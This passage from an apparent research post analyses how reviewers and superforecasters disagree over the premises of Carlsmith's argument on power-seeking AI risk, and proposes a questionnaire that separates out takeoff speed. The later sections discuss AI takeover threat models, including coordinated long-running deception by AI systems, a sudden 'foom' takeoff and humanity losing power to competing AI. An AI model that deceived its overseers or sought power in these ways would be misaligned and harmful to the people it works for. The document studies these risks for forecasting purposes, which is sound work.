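All of these calculations assume that the product of a reviewer's six answers is the risk the reviewer believes in. This is doubtful for both Garfinkel and Kokotajlo. Garfinkel wrote in the comments on the reviews that he was surprised how small his product was and would have predicted something closer to a couple of per cent. If his real view was 2%, his answers are too low by a combined factor of about five, which is as large as his difference from Kokotajlo on alignment.

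Kokotajlo put the overall risk at 65%, although his probabilities for the premises multiply to 43.5%. He attributes the difference partly to the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which splitting a claim into many steps pushes people towards estimates that are too low. They may forget to assume that all the earlier steps have happened, or hesitate to give any single step a probability near 100%. Using his 65% and Garfinkel's 0.4%, the gap is 64.6 points, and a third of it doesn't come from any of the premises. An analyst could raise Kokotajlo's premise probabilities until they multiply to 65%, but would have to guess which ones to raise.

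A group of superforecasters who answered similar questions had the same problem. Their median for the overall risk was 1%, but their medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2% (Carlsmith 2023, *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*). Some of the difference may be harmless, because the product of the medians needn't equal the median of the forecasters' individual products.

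### What holds under every method

The superforecasters' answers are also useful because they disagree with Carlsmith in both directions.

| Premise | Superforecasters | Carlsmith | Share of the gap on the log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building the AI is feasible | 80% | 65% | −6% |
| 2. Incentives are strong | 90% | 80% | −4% |
| 3. Alignment is hard | 58% | 40% | −12% |
| 4. AI does great damage | 25% | 65% | 30% |
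| 5. Humanity loses power | 5% | 40% | 65% |
| 6. That is a catastrophe | 40% | 95% | 27% |

Alignment has a negative share because the superforecasters are more worried about it than Carlsmith is. If they adopted his view of alignment, their total would fall even further below his. Measured in percentage points, alignment's share of the gap between the two products is −1% if it changes first and −47% if it changes last. No order or scale can make it positive. Merging premises 3 to 6 would hide this, because the superforecasters' combined figure for those premises is lower than Carlsmith's (0.3% versus 9.9%).

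So every way of substituting beliefs gives the same direction for each premise's effect on the gap. Each also attributes none of the gap to a premise on which two people agree. Kokotajlo and Thorstad both gave premise 6 a probability of 98%, so it explains none of the difference between their products, even though Kokotajlo's is about two million times Thorstad's.

The ranking of the premises is less secure. It is the same on every scale, and whether each premise is changed first, last or in every possible order, but only when the argument multiplies the probabilities of a fixed list of premises. An analyst can change the ranking by merging two premises or by using only one particular order.

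The size of a share depends even more on the method. Alignment accounts for most of the disagreement between Garfinkel and Kokotajlo if it is changed last, but not on the other three measures in the first table. Feasibility and loss of power also each account for most of the disagreement when changed last. The methods can't settle whether the two reviewers disagree more about alignment or about what happens after alignment fails, because the answer depends on whether the later premises are counted separately.

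The results depend as much on whose estimates are compared as on which method is used. Alignment is the largest single source of disagreement between Garfinkel and Kokotajlo, but the difference over alignment between Carlsmith and the superforecasters narrows their overall gap. More than a quarter of that gap on the log scale comes from premise 6, which Carlsmith regards as substantially a question of ethics, so even perfect forecasts of AI progress might not remove that part.

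### Why these answers give no share for takeoff

Because takeoff speed isn't one of the six premises, nobody can separate a reviewer's view of it from their other answers.

In his review, Leopold Aschenbrenner gave premise 5 a probability of 20%, half of Carlsmith's figure, because he expected many advanced AI systems to keep any rogue one in check. In his answers to the questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), he wrote that the scenarios of doom seemed to rely on either long-running, coordinated deception by AI systems or "foom", a sudden takeoff that leaves one system far ahead. He said that research into how likely these are could substantially change his estimate. Takeoff is therefore a crux for him, but we can't tell from his 20% how likely he thought foom was, or what probability he would give premise 5 if he were sure foom would happen.

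Carlsmith replied that his argument doesn't depend on foom. Humans hold one another in check, but chimpanzees are still powerless next to humans as a whole, and people could be just as powerless next to many competing AI systems. So he and Aschenbrenner might differ on premise 5 because they expect different takeoffs, or because they disagree about what happens in a slow one.

Garfinkel's 11% and Kokotajlo's 84% for takeover are ambiguous in the same way. Suppose both would give takeover a 90% chance after a fast takeoff and 5% after a slow one. Garfinkel must then think a fast takeoff is about 7% likely and Kokotajlo about 93%, and takeoff should get all of the takeover group's 39% Shapley share. Suppose instead that both think fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely, but Kokotajlo expects takeover to follow in either case. Takeoff should then get none of that share. The published answers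 fit both explanations equally well, and they would also fit one in which takeoff affects alignment.

A new questionnaire could separate these stories without being any longer than the old one. Each reviewer would estimate six probabilities:

- that advanced AI is built by the deadline;
- that takeoff is fast, if it is built;
- that alignment is hard, if takeoff is fast;
- that alignment is hard, if takeoff is slow;
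- that a catastrophic takeover follows, if alignment is hard and takeoff is fast;
- that a catastrophic takeover follows, if alignment is hard and takeoff is slow.

The risk is then

P(built) × Σ P(speed) × P(hard | speed) × P(takeover | hard, speed),

where the sum runs over fast and slow takeoffs, and every probability after the first assumes that the AI is built. An analyst could then calculate takeoff's share when it changes first, when it changes last or on average over all orders.

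The reviewers would also need to say whether they think takeoff affects alignment, alignment affects takeoff, or something else affects both, because their answer changes takeoff's share, which went from 80% to 37% or zero in the invented example. They should also estimate the total risk directly, so that any mismatch like Kokotajlo's is visible before anyone divides the gap. The questions would have to define what counts as the start of takeoff, since the superforecasters gave an 80% chance that someone could build Carlsmith's APS systems by 2070 but only a 40% chance of AGI by then.
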